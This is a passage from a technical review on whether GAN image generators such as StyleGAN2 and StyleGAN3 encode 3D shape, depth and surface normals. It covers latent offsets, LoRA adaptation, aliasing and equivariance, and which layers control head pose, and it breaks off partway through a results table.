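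A poor recovered shape may be due more to the fitting method than to the generator. GAN2Shape and GAN2X both got their views from a StyleGAN2 trained on the same celebrity photographs, yet GAN2X's error in the normals was 42% lower. Leaving out the highlights, the smoothness term or the final refinement changed GAN2X's error by at most about 0.2 degrees, so its new way of representing the surface probably explains most of the improvement.

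When Tewari and colleagues tried to fit a sharper surface, they also found that the generator's views don't quite agree with one another. These inconsistencies would have kept the surface from becoming sharp, so they increased the setting that controls sharpness by hand, on a fixed schedule, instead of letting it adjust itself as it normally does. The shape fitted to all the views also visibly differed from the original picture, so they added a final step that adjusts the surface and its colours to that picture alone. No single rigid head fits everything the generator produces for one person, but one can come close enough to be useful.

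### Choosing the viewpoint by layer

Researchers can get several views of cars, horses and birds more directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Image GANs Meet Differentiable Rendering for Inverse Graphics*, found that the scaling factors of the first four layers determine the viewpoint in a 16-layer StyleGAN. When they drew new factors for only those four layers, they got the same car from another side. Drawing new ones for only the other 12 layers gave different cars from the same camera position.

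The researchers chose 39 viewpoints for cars, 22 for horses and 8 for birds, and labelled each with one of 12 compass directions. The labelling took about a minute per category, not counting the time spent choosing good views. They then generated about 55,000 pictures of cars and trained a network to predict a shape from a single picture. The network deforms a sphere into a closed surface, so the shape has a back as well as a front. During training, pairs of views had to fit the same shape, and the camera positions could move away from their rough labels.

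The camera positions after training are perhaps the best evidence in the experiment. In a second run, Zhang and colleagues started with much more accurate positions, calibrated from points marked by hand on one generated car in all 39 views. After training, the cameras from the two runs differed on average by only 1.43 degrees in rotation axis and 0.42 degrees in rotation angle. Labels that give the angle only to the nearest 30 degrees can't supply that precision, so the generated images must constrain the cameras quite tightly.

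The network also did well on photographs of real cars. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an identical network trained on Pascal3D, a set of about 4,000 car photographs with points marked by hand. For each of 220 Pascal3D test photographs, they asked three people which network's shape they preferred. Respondents chose the network trained on generated cars 62% of the time and the other network 26% of the time. The network trained on Pascal3D scored slightly higher on how well its predicted outlines overlapped with the real ones, with 0.80 against 0.76. But that score measures only the side shown in the photograph, while the respondents saw each shape from six directions. When Zhang and colleagues trained without pairs of views, the hidden sides of the cars became clearly worse.

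The horses were better than GAN2Shape's, although Zhang and colleagues present them only as example pictures. So GAN2Shape's trouble with horses came at least partly from the ellipsoid. However, the legs of a generated horse and the posture of a bird shifted a little from one viewpoint to the next. Zhang and colleagues also found no codes that show a car or horse from high above, because few of the training photographs do, and the network had difficulty with the tops of these objects.

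Separating viewpoint from the object resembles Marr's 3D model, but a generator with a collection of learned views could also do this. Its early layers could select a view and its later layers could select a car. Zhang and colleagues' pictures of the feature maps show no recognisable car in the first four layers and a rough outline only in later ones. The layers that set the viewpoint therefore seem to do so before a car shape is visible. The experiment also doesn't cover human faces, where the earliest layers affect face shape and hairstyle as well as pose.

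### Shape in the images or shape in the network

All four methods recover shape from the generator's images, so the shape can only be good if those images have roughly correct parallax and shading. If the generator could only slide and squeeze a flat portrait, the fitted shape would tend towards a flat surface. If it turned every head as if it had the same average depth, everyone would get the same shape. The published tests rule out this second possibility less well than the first.

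This is information about faces, specifically about which pictures belong together. One generator could store a complete head and project it, while another could combine stored views using Ullman and Basri's weights. At moderate angles, GAN2Shape would fit the same depth map to the pictures from both. Because the fit depends only on the pictures, making it more accurate could not distinguish the two generators.

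Pan and colleagues train a separate network to output the depth map in GAN2Shape, keeping the generator's weights fixed. They conclude that GANs capture enough knowledge to recover 3D shapes, which is reasonable if it means that the images a generator can make constrain the shape. GAN2Shape does not examine the generator's internal values, so it does not show whether any layer of StyleGAN represents that shape and uses it to place the nose.

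## Producing depth and normal maps with a fixed latent offset

GAN2Shape computes depth outside the generator, by fitting a surface to its pictures. Bhattad, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, got StyleGAN2 to output a depth map itself. They take the latent code of a generated bedroom and add a certain vector, and the generator produces a depth map of that bedroom in place of the picture. The same vector works for the other bedrooms the generator makes, and a different vector produces surface normals. If $G(w)$ is the picture, there is one offset $d_c$ for each property $c$ such that

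$$G(w + d_c) \approx \text{the map of property } c \text{ for the scene in } G(w)$$

The offset is the same for every $w$, and the generator's weights don't change. Other researchers had trained this StyleGAN2 on ordinary photographs of bedrooms, without any depth or normal maps. Bhattad and colleagues also show example normal and depth maps from generators of faces and churches, but all their measurements are for indoor scenes.

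Such maps are called intrinsic images, a term Barrow and Tenenbaum introduced in 1978 for images that record a property of the visible surface at each point, such as its distance, orientation or reflectance. Like Marr's 2.5D sketch, they leave out everything the camera can't see. So even a perfect result would show only that the generator has a viewer-centred map, and would not be evidence that it represents the whole room or head.

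### Finding the offset

The search needs examples of the right answer, and these come from existing networks that estimate a property from a picture. Bhattad and colleagues used Omnidata-v2 for normals and ZoeDepth for depth. They generate a bedroom, run the reference network on it, and compare the resulting map with the generator's output when the current offset is added to the code. Then they adjust the offset to reduce the difference. Over many bedrooms, this solves

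$$d_c = \arg\min_d \; \mathbb{E}_w \big[ L\big(P_c(G(w)),\; G(w+d)\big) \big]$$

where $P_c$ is the reference network and $L$ is the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. Loss functions designed for a particular property made little difference, although one based on angles slightly improved the normals.

The offset lies in W+, so it can change the code differently at each layer input. A StyleGAN2 that makes 256×256 images has 14 of these inputs, so the search must find 7,168 numbers. Bhattad and colleagues used 2,000 generated scenes, though about 200 were often enough. One search took less than two minutes on a single graphics processor.

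### How closely the maps match

Generated bedroom images have no measured depth, so Bhattad and colleagues treat the reference network's map as the truth and measure the average absolute difference between it and the GAN's map. They do the same for several other networks that estimate depth or normals from images, for comparison.

| Source of the map | Error in normals | Error in depth |
|---|---|---|
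| StyleGAN2 with a fixed offset | 0.0834 | 0.1019 |
| Omnidata-v2 | (reference) | 0.1237 |
| Omnidata-v1 | 0.0501 | 0.1280 |
| Cross-task consistency network | 0.0502 | 0.1390 |
| The same network's baseline version | 0.0511 | 0.1388 |

StyleGAN2's depth error is 18% lower than the best comparison network's, but its error in normals is about two thirds higher than the other networks'. In the example pictures, its maps show the room's layout correctly but are less sharp than the best reference maps.

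The depth result is less impressive than it looks, because Bhattad and colleagues fitted the offset to ZoeDepth and then scored it against ZoeDepth, while the comparison networks were trained on other data. Suppose ZoeDepth always puts the far wall at 4 metres when it is really at 5. An offset that reproduced this error would get a perfect score, and a network that correctly put the wall at 5 would score badly. The table therefore shows that StyleGAN2 can imitate ZoeDepth fairly well, but not which network is closest to the true depth.

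The comparison for normals has the same problem, but the offset still did worse. The offset may also have been at a disadvantage, because Omnidata-v1 is the predecessor of the reference network and probably makes some of the same mistakes.

As with aligned faces, an average depth map might do fairly well because bedrooms have a regular layout. Without a comparison to that average, it is hard to tell how much of the score comes from capturing the depth of the individual room.

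### Changing the light

Relighting a scene is a stronger test, because the search didn't optimise for it. Turning on a lamp changes the brightness of a wall but not the direction it faces, so a correct normal map should stay the same. Bhattad and colleagues relit 214 generated scenes in 16 ways each, using StyLitGAN, a related method that finds latent offsets for lighting. They then added the normals offset to get the code $w + d_{\text{light}} + d_{\text{normal}}$, and compared each normal map with the scene's average over all 16 lightings.

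Relighting the faces hardly changed StyleGAN2's normals. The normals that regression networks estimated from the relit pictures shifted by about 8 degrees on average and by up to 14 degrees. This is evidence against one simple explanation of the maps, that StyleGAN2's late layers convert the brightness of the finished picture into something that resembles relief. If they did, the new lighting should have changed StyleGAN2's normals too.

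Stable normals aren't necessarily accurate, though, since even a blank map would be perfectly stable. StyleGAN2's normals are blurrier than the others, which probably makes them less sensitive to any change. The regression networks may also have performed poorly on generated images with unnatural lighting, or the relighting may have slightly changed the shape of the room. A fairer test would also vary the shape while keeping the light fixed, to check that the normals change with the shape.

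The researchers also searched separately for albedo and shading offsets. Multiplying the two maps should reproduce the original picture, and StyleGAN2's maps came closer to doing so than those from the network that guided the search, even though nothing in the search required the product to match. But a poor decomposition can also pass this test. If the albedo map is a copy of the picture and the shading map is white everywhere, the product is perfect. The result is meaningful only if the shadows are gone from the albedo map, which readers have to judge from the example pictures.

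### How much a fixed offset can compute

The best argument for taking the maps seriously is that the offset can't produce them by itself. It has only 7,168 numbers, so it can't have memorised two thousand depth maps, which contain 131 million values at this resolution. The offset is also the same for every scene, so any difference between one room's depth map and the next must come from $w$ and the generator's own layers.

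Here one offset has to work for every picture, whereas Abdal and colleagues fitted a new W+ code to each picture when they made cats and cars with a generator of human faces. Their results therefore do little to weaken this argument, even though they suggest that W+ codes can produce almost anything.

It is possible to work out part of what the offset does. As in SeFa, adding $d$ to the code changes a layer's scaling factors $s$ by the same amount for every scene, $\delta = Ad$, where $A$ is the matrix of the layer's affine map. Now consider one of the small layers that turn feature maps into colours. If $f_i(p)$ is the value of feature map $i$ at pixel $p$ and $c_i$ is its weight for, say, red, then the layer's output, apart from a constant, becomes

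$$\sum_i c_i s_i f_i(p) \;+\; \sum_i c_i \delta_i f_i(p)$$

The first sum is the layer's normal contribution to the picture. The second is a weighted sum of feature maps with the same weights for every scene, which is what a linear probe of activations computes. If the offset acted only on these layers, a good depth map would be strong evidence that depth is easy to decode, because the second sum would have to supply the depth and cancel out the picture.

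The offset also affects all the other layers, which makes it more powerful and the evidence harder to interpret. It changes the feature maps, and the later layers, with their millions of trained weights, process the altered values. A vector too small to compute depth can therefore still cause a large network to compute something it doesn't normally compute. The general objection that a probe may compute the result itself applies less strongly here, because the generator's own weights would do the extra computation.

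For bedrooms, the redirected network might simply assign depth by object type. Bhattad and colleagues also found offsets that mark all the pixels belonging to beds, pillows, lamps, windows or paintings. These matched a reference network's labels with an average overlap of 82.0%, against 87.7% for a specialist network. The generator therefore encodes which object each region belongs to, in a form that an offset can turn into shades of grey. An offset could produce a rough depth map by giving beds a "near" shade and windows a "far" one. This would require knowing where objects usually are in a room, but little about the shape of their surfaces. Measuring depth within a single object would help test this explanation, for instance by checking whether the map places the far end of a bed further away than the near end by the right amount.

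### Swapping left and right

To test whether an offset could make StyleGAN2 perform arbitrary image-processing tasks, Bhattad and colleagues used the same procedure to look for one that swaps the left and right halves of the image. They didn't find one. They conclude that StyleGAN is not a general image-processing machine and that its success is specific to properties of the visible surface.

One failed task is too little evidence for the conclusion, and this task was unusually hard for StyleGAN. A scaling factor strengthens or weakens a whole feature map, so an offset can't directly move the contents of the left half of the image to the right. In generators trained on aligned faces, changing $w$ can't even shift a face a modest distance. A StyleGAN with no information about depth would presumably fail the swapping task too.

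Depth maps, however, line up with the picture pixel by pixel. A more informative control would be a map that also lines up with the picture but has no connection to surfaces, such as one that combines colours and positions by an arbitrary rule. If an offset could produce that map as easily as a depth map, the depth result would be much less convincing. If it couldn't, the result would be much more convincing than it is with the swapping test alone.

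### Real photographs and other generators

When Bhattad and colleagues inverted real photographs and added an offset to the resulting codes, they didn't reliably get the right maps. They attribute this to the inversion methods, which reproduce the picture without keeping the code in the part of latent space where the offset works. That seems plausible, because Tov and colleagues had already found that very different codes can produce nearly the same picture. Only real rooms have measured depth, so this failure also leaves no way to check the maps against ground truth.

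The method also did poorly with StyleGAN-XL, a larger GAN trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs of a thousand kinds of object. Even when the search used 10,000 generated images, the outputs only resembled normal maps and lacked detail. Either this generator encodes surfaces less well, or it encodes them in a form that one fixed offset can't extract.

### Small weight updates for face generators

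Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Lora*, used a more flexible method and applied it to several kinds of generator, including three trained on the face photographs of FFHQ. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a network's original weights alone and adds a small trainable correction to some of them. In StyleGAN, Du and colleagues add it to the affine maps, $Aw + b$, that compute the scaling factors:

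$$s' = Aw + b + UVw$$

The matrix $V$ reduces the 512 numbers in $w$ to 8, and $U$ turns those 8 into a change for each scaling factor. The training procedure is otherwise close to the offset search. For every code, the adapted generator should output the map that a reference network produces from the original picture. The reference network is again Omnidata-v2 for normals and ZoeDepth for depth.

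Unlike a fixed offset, the term $UVw$ changes from scene to scene. For StyleGAN2 it has about 140,000 trainable parameters, roughly twenty times as many as the offset but only 0.57% of the size of the generator.

Du and colleagues generated 500 images with each GAN and compared the GAN's maps with the reference networks' maps. They also rated the maps by eye.

| Generator | Training images | Average error in normals | Pixels with depth within a factor of 1.25 | Rating of normals | Rating of depth |
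|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | Faces | 19.97° | 62% | Partial | Partial |
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 16.93° | 91% | Good | Partial |
| StyleGAN-XL | Faces | 15.28° | 94% | Good | Partial |
| StyleGAN2 | Bedrooms | 13.94° | 67% | Good | Good |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | 24.09° | 38% | Failed | Failed |

(VQGAN isn't a StyleGAN. It composes an image piece by piece from a learned vocabulary of patches.)

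Both StyleGANs produced good normal maps for faces, but none of the three face generators produced depth maps that Du and colleagues considered high quality, even though both StyleGANs scored higher on depth for faces than StyleGAN2 did for bedrooms. One reason may be that a portrait can score well without accurate facial depth. A face a metre from the camera is perhaps 15 centimetres deep from nose to ears, so a flat mask at the right distance would be within a factor of 1.25 of the correct depth everywhere. If the reference maps keep these proportions, the score mostly measures whether the generator separates the head from the background. ZoeDepth's own maps may also be poor for faces, since it is a general-purpose network.

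The 17-degree error in the normals is also hard to judge without knowing what error an average face would give. On Pan and colleagues' synthetic faces, the average of all the depth maps gave an error of 23 degrees, and a flat surface gave 43 degrees. Those heads face in different directions and the references are different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a generator could score respectably on aligned portraits while capturing only part of the individual's relief.

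Du and colleagues also compared their normals with those from a fixed offset on the same 500 generated images. LoRA reduced one error measure from 46.65 to 23.55 and the other from 16.64 to 10.92. The second measure appears to be the average absolute difference multiplied by 100, as in their other tables. The offset's error would then be 0.1664, almost exactly twice the 0.0834 that Bhattad and colleagues found, as expected if one team stored normals on a scale from −1 to 1 and the other from 0 to 1. On that reading, LoRA reduces StyleGAN2's error to about 0.055, close to the specialist networks' 0.050. The generator would then contain considerably more information about surfaces than a fixed offset can extract, unless LoRA's extra trainable numbers do some of the estimation.

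### Is LoRA learning the geometry?

Du and colleagues tested whether LoRA could produce normals without relying on what the network had learned by applying it to a network with random weights. The network failed to produce usable normals, so the small correction isn't enough by itself. But they ran this control on Stable Diffusion, which is a diffusion model, not a GAN. Random weights also remove everything a network has learned about images, including edges, objects and textures. The control therefore shows that LoRA needs a trained network, but not whether that network had learned depth or only features from which depth is easy to work out.

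Two further experiments, also on Stable Diffusion, suggest that the correction doesn't add much. Its size had little effect, since reducing its 8 intermediate numbers to 2 raised the average error in normals only from 20.31 to 22.28 degrees, and increasing them to 32 didn't help. It also needed little training data. The error fell from 27.73 degrees with 250 examples to 20.31 with 4,000, then stopped improving.

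With 4,000 examples, a linear probe had an error of 28.52 degrees, and retraining the whole network gave 28.03. Du and colleagues infer from the probe's poor result that the information is spread across many layers. They may be right, but LoRA's advantage could come from doing more computation, since it alters the processing in every layer, while a linear probe only adds up values that are already there.

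Stable Diffusion can take a photograph as input, so the adapted model's predictions could be compared with measured surfaces. On a collection of real scenes with known depth, its median error in normals was 12.54 degrees, against 13.36 for Omnidata-v2, the network that had supplied its training targets. Its average error was higher, at 20.31 degrees against 18.90. Outperforming Omnidata-v2 on some measures suggests that the model used some information beyond those targets, although it had also trained on photographs from the same collection.

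But unlike StyleGAN, a network that receives a photograph can estimate depth from it like any other depth-estimation network, whether or not it uses depth to make pictures. DINOv2, an image-recognition network that doesn't generate anything, did about as well with LoRA, with an average error of 19.74 degrees. So training on images in general seems to be enough to make surface normals easy to obtain, and the result may be weak evidence about how networks generate images.

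The maps were more accurate when the generator was better. Of the three face generators, VQGAN makes the least realistic pictures (an FID of 9.6), followed by StyleGAN2 (3.62) and StyleGAN-XL (2.19), and their errors in normals fall in the same order. *Generative Models* (Du, Kolkin and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the same paper, reports a similar trend for three successive releases of Stable Diffusion, whose errors fell from 21.84 to 21.41 to 20.31 degrees. Du and colleagues take this as support for the idea that generators learn about surfaces in order to make good pictures. The trend fits that idea, but the evidence is two series of three models each. Reference networks also probably make more mistakes on unrealistic pictures, which would produce the same trend.

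None of this shows that StyleGAN uses the depth it can be made to output. It doesn't normally produce a depth map, and the offset or LoRA makes it output the map instead of the picture, so researchers can't see whether changing the map would have moved the nose in the picture. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how generators use this information when they make images.

### Depth maps from later generators

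More recent work has applied the idea to much larger models. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) continued training Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, on data that included a small share of examples in which the requested picture is a depth map, a normal map or a map of objects. A user can give the resulting model, Vision Banana, a photograph and a written request for its depth map.

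To measure accuracy in metres, the researchers needed a colour code that they could convert back into distances. With their settings, a distance of $d$ metres becomes

$$f(d) = 1 - \frac{1}{(1 + d/10)^2}$$

which is 0 at the camera and approaches 1 far away. This number then determines a colour along a path from black to white through the other colours. Half of the range covers the first 4.1 metres, where precision matters most.

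These results avoid a major weakness of the StyleGAN experiments, because the tests use real scenes with measured depth, and none of the training data came from the test collections. All the depth examples in training were computer-generated. Across four collections, Vision Banana's depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for an average of 92.9% of pixels, compared with 91.8% for Depth Anything 3, a leading specialist model. Its average error in normals was 18.9 degrees, compared with 19.6 for the specialist Lotus-2. On nuScenes, a collection of street scenes, it did worse than several specialists, scoring 64.3% for depth, compared with 84.0% for the best specialist, which had not trained on nuScenes.

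Gabeur and colleagues argue that Nano Banana Pro already had the representations it needed, and that the extra training mainly taught it the format of the answer. The small share of new examples makes this plausible. But unlike a fixed offset, the extra training can change the model's weights, so it is harder to separate what the model had already learned from what it learned from the depth examples. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) offers an open version of the recipe, which should make such comparisons easier for other researchers.

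One experiment in *Video Generative Models as Geometry Learner* (2026) bears more directly on the link between making pictures and estimating surfaces. Its model, GeoNeXt, learns to output depth and normal maps as if they were video frames, and also to reproduce the input picture. When the researchers stopped requiring it to reproduce the picture, both kinds of map became noticeably less accurate.

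## Which layers of StyleGAN3 hold pose and surface position

Bhattad and colleagues added each offset to the code at every layer at once, so their depth maps don't show which layers of the generator hold information about depth. To find out, researchers can change the code at only some layers, or they can look at each layer's feature maps. StyleGAN3 suits both approaches because its designers rebuilt the generator so that fine detail such as skin and hair would move with the face.

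### Texture sticking

When StyleGAN2's latent code changes gradually and a head turns, the outline of the face moves smoothly, but beard hairs and skin texture often stay at the same pixels. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) calls this texture sticking.

"Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks", the StyleGAN3 paper, gives two ways to see in still pictures that StyleGAN2's fine details tend to stay at the same pixels when they should move. The first is to average many images generated from very similar codes. Every detail should shift slightly from image to image and blur the average, but with StyleGAN2 an animal's fur stays sharp. The second is to take the same short column of pixels from each frame of a gradual transition and set the columns side by side. Moving hairs should trace changing lines, but StyleGAN2's hairs mostly trace straight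 horizontal streaks.

When a real head moves, its nose and pores move with it. In StyleGAN2, the coarse features mainly determine whether a finer feature appears, and have much less influence on its exact position. When a StyleGAN2 head turns, its skin texture therefore doesn't move rigidly with it, even if its eyes and nose move correctly. This may be one reason the StyleGAN2 views that GAN2X used to reconstruct surfaces weren't quite consistent with one another.

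Ordinary training does little to discourage texture sticking, because the discriminator evaluates each image separately, and a portrait can look realistic even with its pores a few pixels out of place.

### How pixel coordinates leak into the generator

A convolution applies the same weights at every position, but Karras and colleagues found several unintended sources of positional information that let a layer tie a hair to a particular pixel. These include the edges of the feature maps and the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds at each pixel. The hardest to remove is aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for a grid appears on it as a coarser one.

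A grid with $s$ samples across the picture can represent waves of up to $s/2$ cycles. With 8 samples, a wave of 7 cycles is too fast. Its value at sample number $k$ is

$$\cos(2\pi \cdot 7k/8) = \cos(2\pi k/8)$$

which is also the value of a wave with a single cycle. If the fast wave moves to the right by a distance $\delta$, the samples become

$$\cos\big(2\pi \cdot 7(k/8 - \delta)\big) = \cos\big(2\pi (k/8 + 7\delta)\big)$$

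so on the grid a slow wave seems to move left, and seven times as far. Aliased detail therefore doesn't follow the feature that produced it.

StyleGAN2 introduces aliasing at two points. One is when it doubles the resolution of a feature map, because the filter leaves a trace of the old pixel grid. The effect is clearest in the crudest method of doubling, which copies each pixel into a block of four. The edges of the blocks show which columns are even and which are odd, which gives one binary digit of a pixel's position. Going from 4×4 to 1024×1024 takes eight doublings, and eight binary digits are enough to locate a column among the 256 that come from one starting pixel. StyleGAN2's filter is smoother and leaves a fainter trace, but Karras and colleagues found that the network can amplify even the slightest aliasing and combine it across scales.

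Aliases also arise at the nonlinearity, a function that the network applies to every number after a convolution. StyleGAN's version keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones, which puts a sharp corner into a smooth wave. A sharp corner contains arbitrarily fast waves, and those too fast for the grid become aliases.

### Rebuilding the generator

StyleGAN3's designers wanted any shift or rotation of the pattern at the generator's input to shift or rotate the finished picture in the same way. If $z_0$ is the input pattern (unrelated to the latent code $z$), $g$ is the synthesis network and $t$ is a shift or rotation, the goal is

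$$g(t[z_0]; w) = t[g(z_0; w)]$$

This property is equivariance. If every layer has it, coarse features carry the finer ones along with them. Karras and colleagues made these main changes:

- The input is now a set of sine waves (Fourier features) with at most two cycles across the picture, in place of a constant 4×4 grid. A wave is easy to shift by any distance, even half a pixel, because only its phase has to change, meaning the point in its cycle at which it starts. A small learned layer computes four numbers from $w$, two for an angle of rotation and two for a shift, and applies them to the waves.
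- The generator no longer adds noise at each pixel.
- Feature maps extend ten pixels beyond the picture on every side, which keeps the edges away from the visible part.
- Around each nonlinearity, the network temporarily doubles the resolution, applies the function, filters out the waves that are too fast, and halves the resolution again.
- All layers except those near the output carry only waves well below the limit of their grids. In the first layer, the filters now weaken unwanted frequencies by 480 decibels instead of 42.

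These changes produce version T, for translation. Version R, for rotation, also replaces the 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 ones. A 1×1 convolution combines the feature maps at a single pixel without using neighbouring pixels, so it has no preferred direction. In version R, only the filters that change resolution spread information between pixels. Karras and colleagues made the downsampling filters circular in all layers except the last two.

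To measure the result, they generate a picture and shift it, then shift the input waves by the same distance and generate the picture again. The score EQ-T compares the two where they overlap:

$$\text{EQ-T} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{2^2}{\text{mean squared difference}}$$

The 2 is the full range of the colour values, from −1 to 1. The score is in decibels, and each extra 20 decibels makes the typical difference ten times smaller. EQ-R is the same measure for rotations by any angle. The appendices to *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* describe shifts of up to an eighth of the picture's width in each direction, using 50,000 random combinations of face and shift. They also report that results look good above about 50 decibels for shifts and at about 40 for rotations.

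The scores below are for unaligned 1024×1024 images of faces, in which heads keep their natural tilt and may be off-centre. Each percentage is the score converted into a typical error, as a share of the colour range.

| Generator | EQ-T | Error after shifting | EQ-R | Error after rotating | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with wave input | 15.89 | 16% | 10.79 | 29% | 3.79 |
| StyleGAN3-T | 61.69 | 0.08% | 13.95 | 20% | 3.67 |
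| StyleGAN3-R | 64.78 | 0.06% | 47.64 | 0.4% | 3.66 |

The StyleGAN2 in this comparison uses the new wave input because the original constant input can't be shifted precisely enough to measure. FID barely differs between the three models, which confirms that realism in single pictures is weak evidence that detail moves properly.

In tests at lower resolution, removing the noise on its own didn't help, presumably because aliasing still supplied the same information. But putting the noise back into the finished version T cut EQ-T from 63.01 to 24.46. The last change made to reach version T, adjusting the filters layer by layer, had raised EQ-T from 45.20 to 63.01.

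None of this is evidence about three-dimensional shape yet. Shifts and in-plane rotations only move an image within its own plane, so a generator of flat faces could score just as well. The scores are also almost the same whether the training photographs are aligned faces (61.21 and 64.76 for shifts) or beaches (59.33 and 63.66). This kind of equivariance comes from the design of the layers, regardless of what the generator has learned to draw.

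### Feature maps that encode phase

Karras and colleagues displayed the networks' internal feature maps three at a time, as the red, green and blue channels of an image. All the maps in StyleGAN2 seemed to encode magnitude, or how strongly a pattern is present at each place, but some in the redesigned StyleGAN3 encoded phase instead.

An invented example shows how phase can give a position. Let $u$ be the distance along the skin from the nose towards the ear, and suppose that two feature maps contain

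$$\cos(2\pi u/\lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \sin(2\pi u/\lambda)$$

With a wavelength $\lambda$ of 8 units, the values 0 and 1 mean that $u$ is 2, 10 or 18, and maps with a longer wavelength can show which one. A later layer can then draw a freckle wherever this combination of values occurs. If the face moves and the wave pattern moves with it, the freckle moves too.

Karras and colleagues interpret the phase maps as a coordinate system attached to the surfaces of objects. They reason that the network can no longer place detail by pixel coordinates, so it has to develop its own coordinates. The patterns looked somewhat better defined in version R than in version T.

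Such coordinates would give a point's position along the visible surface but not its depth. They are therefore neither a depth map nor a mesh, which would list points in space and the polygons that join them. The evidence consists of example images. Karras and colleagues didn't decode positions from the maps, check that a given combination of values stays on the same patch of skin in every view, or alter the maps to see whether the detail moved.

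Surface coordinates could still contain depth indirectly. They would match points on a head across two views, and those matches determine depth if the angle between the views is known. But the example images don't show that the network performs this calculation.

Some of the videos that accompany the paper show heads turning, which the equivariance scores don't test. Karras and colleagues created small head movements with directions from GANSpace and SeFa. Even during these movements, facial hair and skin texture visibly stuck to the screen in StyleGAN2, but they moved with the face in StyleGAN3.

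Another video suggests caution in interpreting this attachment. In generators trained on painted portraits, StyleGAN2 left brushstrokes and cracks in the paint at fixed pixels, while in StyleGAN3 they moved with the sitter. The cracks in a real painting belong to the flat canvas, so StyleGAN3 seems to attach fine detail to whatever coarse shape lies beneath it, even detail that isn't on the skin. This behavior is expected from the design and requires no information about which surfaces exist in space.

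*3DHumanGAN* (2022) describes a generator of whole people that takes a 3D body pose as input. It reports similar feature maps, which stay consistent across poses, viewing angles and appearances. These consistent maps appeared with one method of rescaling the feature maps but not with another. The paper suggests that they form an internal coordinate system for mapping textures to the 3D surface, but it again supports this with a set of example pictures. Because the generator receives 3D information from outside, its maps also aren't evidence that photographs alone are enough to produce such coordinates.

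### Teeth that stay in the wrong place

Karras and colleagues report that in StyleGAN3's FFHQ results, the teeth do not move correctly when the head turns. They suspect the cause is the discriminator, which they left unchanged and which may have come to favour front teeth at certain pixel positions. That is plausible for aligned photographs, where the mouth is always in about the same place.

The flaw is compatible with the nearly perfect EQ-T scores because those tests move the input waves while keeping the code $w$ fixed. Turning a head requires a different $w$, and with a different $w$ the generator can draw the teeth anywhere. Equivariant layers make it easy for detail to follow the face, but training determines whether it does. The teeth are also the clearest sign in this work that StyleGAN3 doesn't render a single rigid head from successive angles, since doing so would move the teeth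 along with the jaw.

### Which codes set the pose

Alaluf and colleagues looked for pose in the latent codes. Their StyleGAN3 takes 16 codes, $w_0$ to $w_{15}$, which are normally all identical. The first, $w_0$, sets only the rotation and shift of the input waves, and each of the others adjusts the weights of one layer.

In one experiment, the researchers held $w_0$ and $w_1$ fixed and replaced the other fourteen codes with new random ones. The pictures showed different people, all in the same head pose. In another, they changed only $w_1$, which tilted the face and also changed its shape and eyes. They conclude that later layers add no further shift or rotation, so $w_0$ and $w_1$ determine both for practical purposes.

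Tilting a face and turning it sideways work differently in StyleGAN3. Tilting towards a shoulder is a rotation within the picture, and the generator has explicit parameters for this. If $r$ is an angle and $t_x$ and $t_y$ are distances, Alaluf and colleagues write the adjusted picture as

$$y = G(w; (r, t_x, t_y))$$

A user can set these values directly, and they work even in a generator trained only on upright, centred faces. A user can also straighten the faces of an unaligned generator by setting $w_0$ to its average value, although a slight tilt sometimes remains because $w_1$ also affects tilt.

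StyleGAN3 has no such parameter for turning the head left or right. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), a study that made test faces with both StyleGAN3 and a morphable model, notes that the morphable model gives precise control over pose, while StyleGAN3 gives no explicit control. Users can still turn StyleGAN3's heads by editing $w$, as Haas and colleagues did with landmarks.

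$w_0$ affects the picture only through four numbers that describe a flat movement, so it cannot turn a head sideways. If pictures with fixed $w_0$ and $w_1$ do share the same yaw, $w_1$ must be responsible for it. The evidence is weaker for yaw than for tilt, because Alaluf and colleagues present the experiment as a test of rotation within the picture. They illustrate the shared pose with examples and report no measured angles.

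The style-mixing pictures in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* are compatible with this but less precise. When Karras and colleagues combined codes 0 to 6 from one face with the rest from another, the result had the first face's head pose, broad facial shape, hair length and glasses. Colouring and finer features came mostly from the second. The examples are hand-picked, and neither source reliably determined whether the result looked masculine or feminine.

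Alaluf and colleagues also scored how well each latent space separates attributes, using the same measure that Wu and colleagues had applied to StyleGAN2. For the generator trained on aligned faces, W scored 0.47 for disentanglement and StyleSpace 0.89, compared with 0.54 and 0.75 in StyleGAN2. So a single number in StyleSpace is more likely to affect only one attribute in StyleGAN3 than in StyleGAN2, while a single number in W is less likely to. But StyleSpace's score for completeness, which is high when one number is enough to control an attribute, was lower in StyleGAN3 (0.76 compared with 0.87). The attributes are mostly things like hair and expression, so the scores don't show how well these spaces separate pose.

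When Alaluf and colleagues gave every layer an unrelated code, StyleGAN3's faces looked unnatural, with many more artefacts than StyleGAN2's. An experiment that mixes many codes could therefore assign pose to the wrong layer because the face is too distorted. This is less likely in the experiment with $w_0$ and $w_1$, since the other fourteen layers shared one code.

### The same question in other StyleGANs

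Earlier StyleGANs also set the pose near the input. Zhang and colleagues found that for cars, the first four of 16 layers determine the viewpoint. *Generative Fields* (He, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025) offers an explanation based on each layer's generative field, the area of the finished picture that a single value at the layer's input can influence. In a StyleGAN2 that makes 256×256 images, the field is 251 pixels wide for convolution 2, 59 pixels for convolution 6 and 11 pixels for convolution 10, counting from 0. The average face is about 142 pixels wide, so a value entering convolution 10 can change a patch of skin but can't move a whole head.

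To test this, the researchers trained a network that copies the head pose and expression of a reference photograph onto a generated face by changing StyleSpace factors. They then limited the changes to some layers and measured the results on 100 edited faces. Lower values for both errors and a higher value for identity are better.

| Convolutions the edit could change | Width of generative fields (pixels) | Pose error | Expression error | Identity |
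|---|---|---|---|---|
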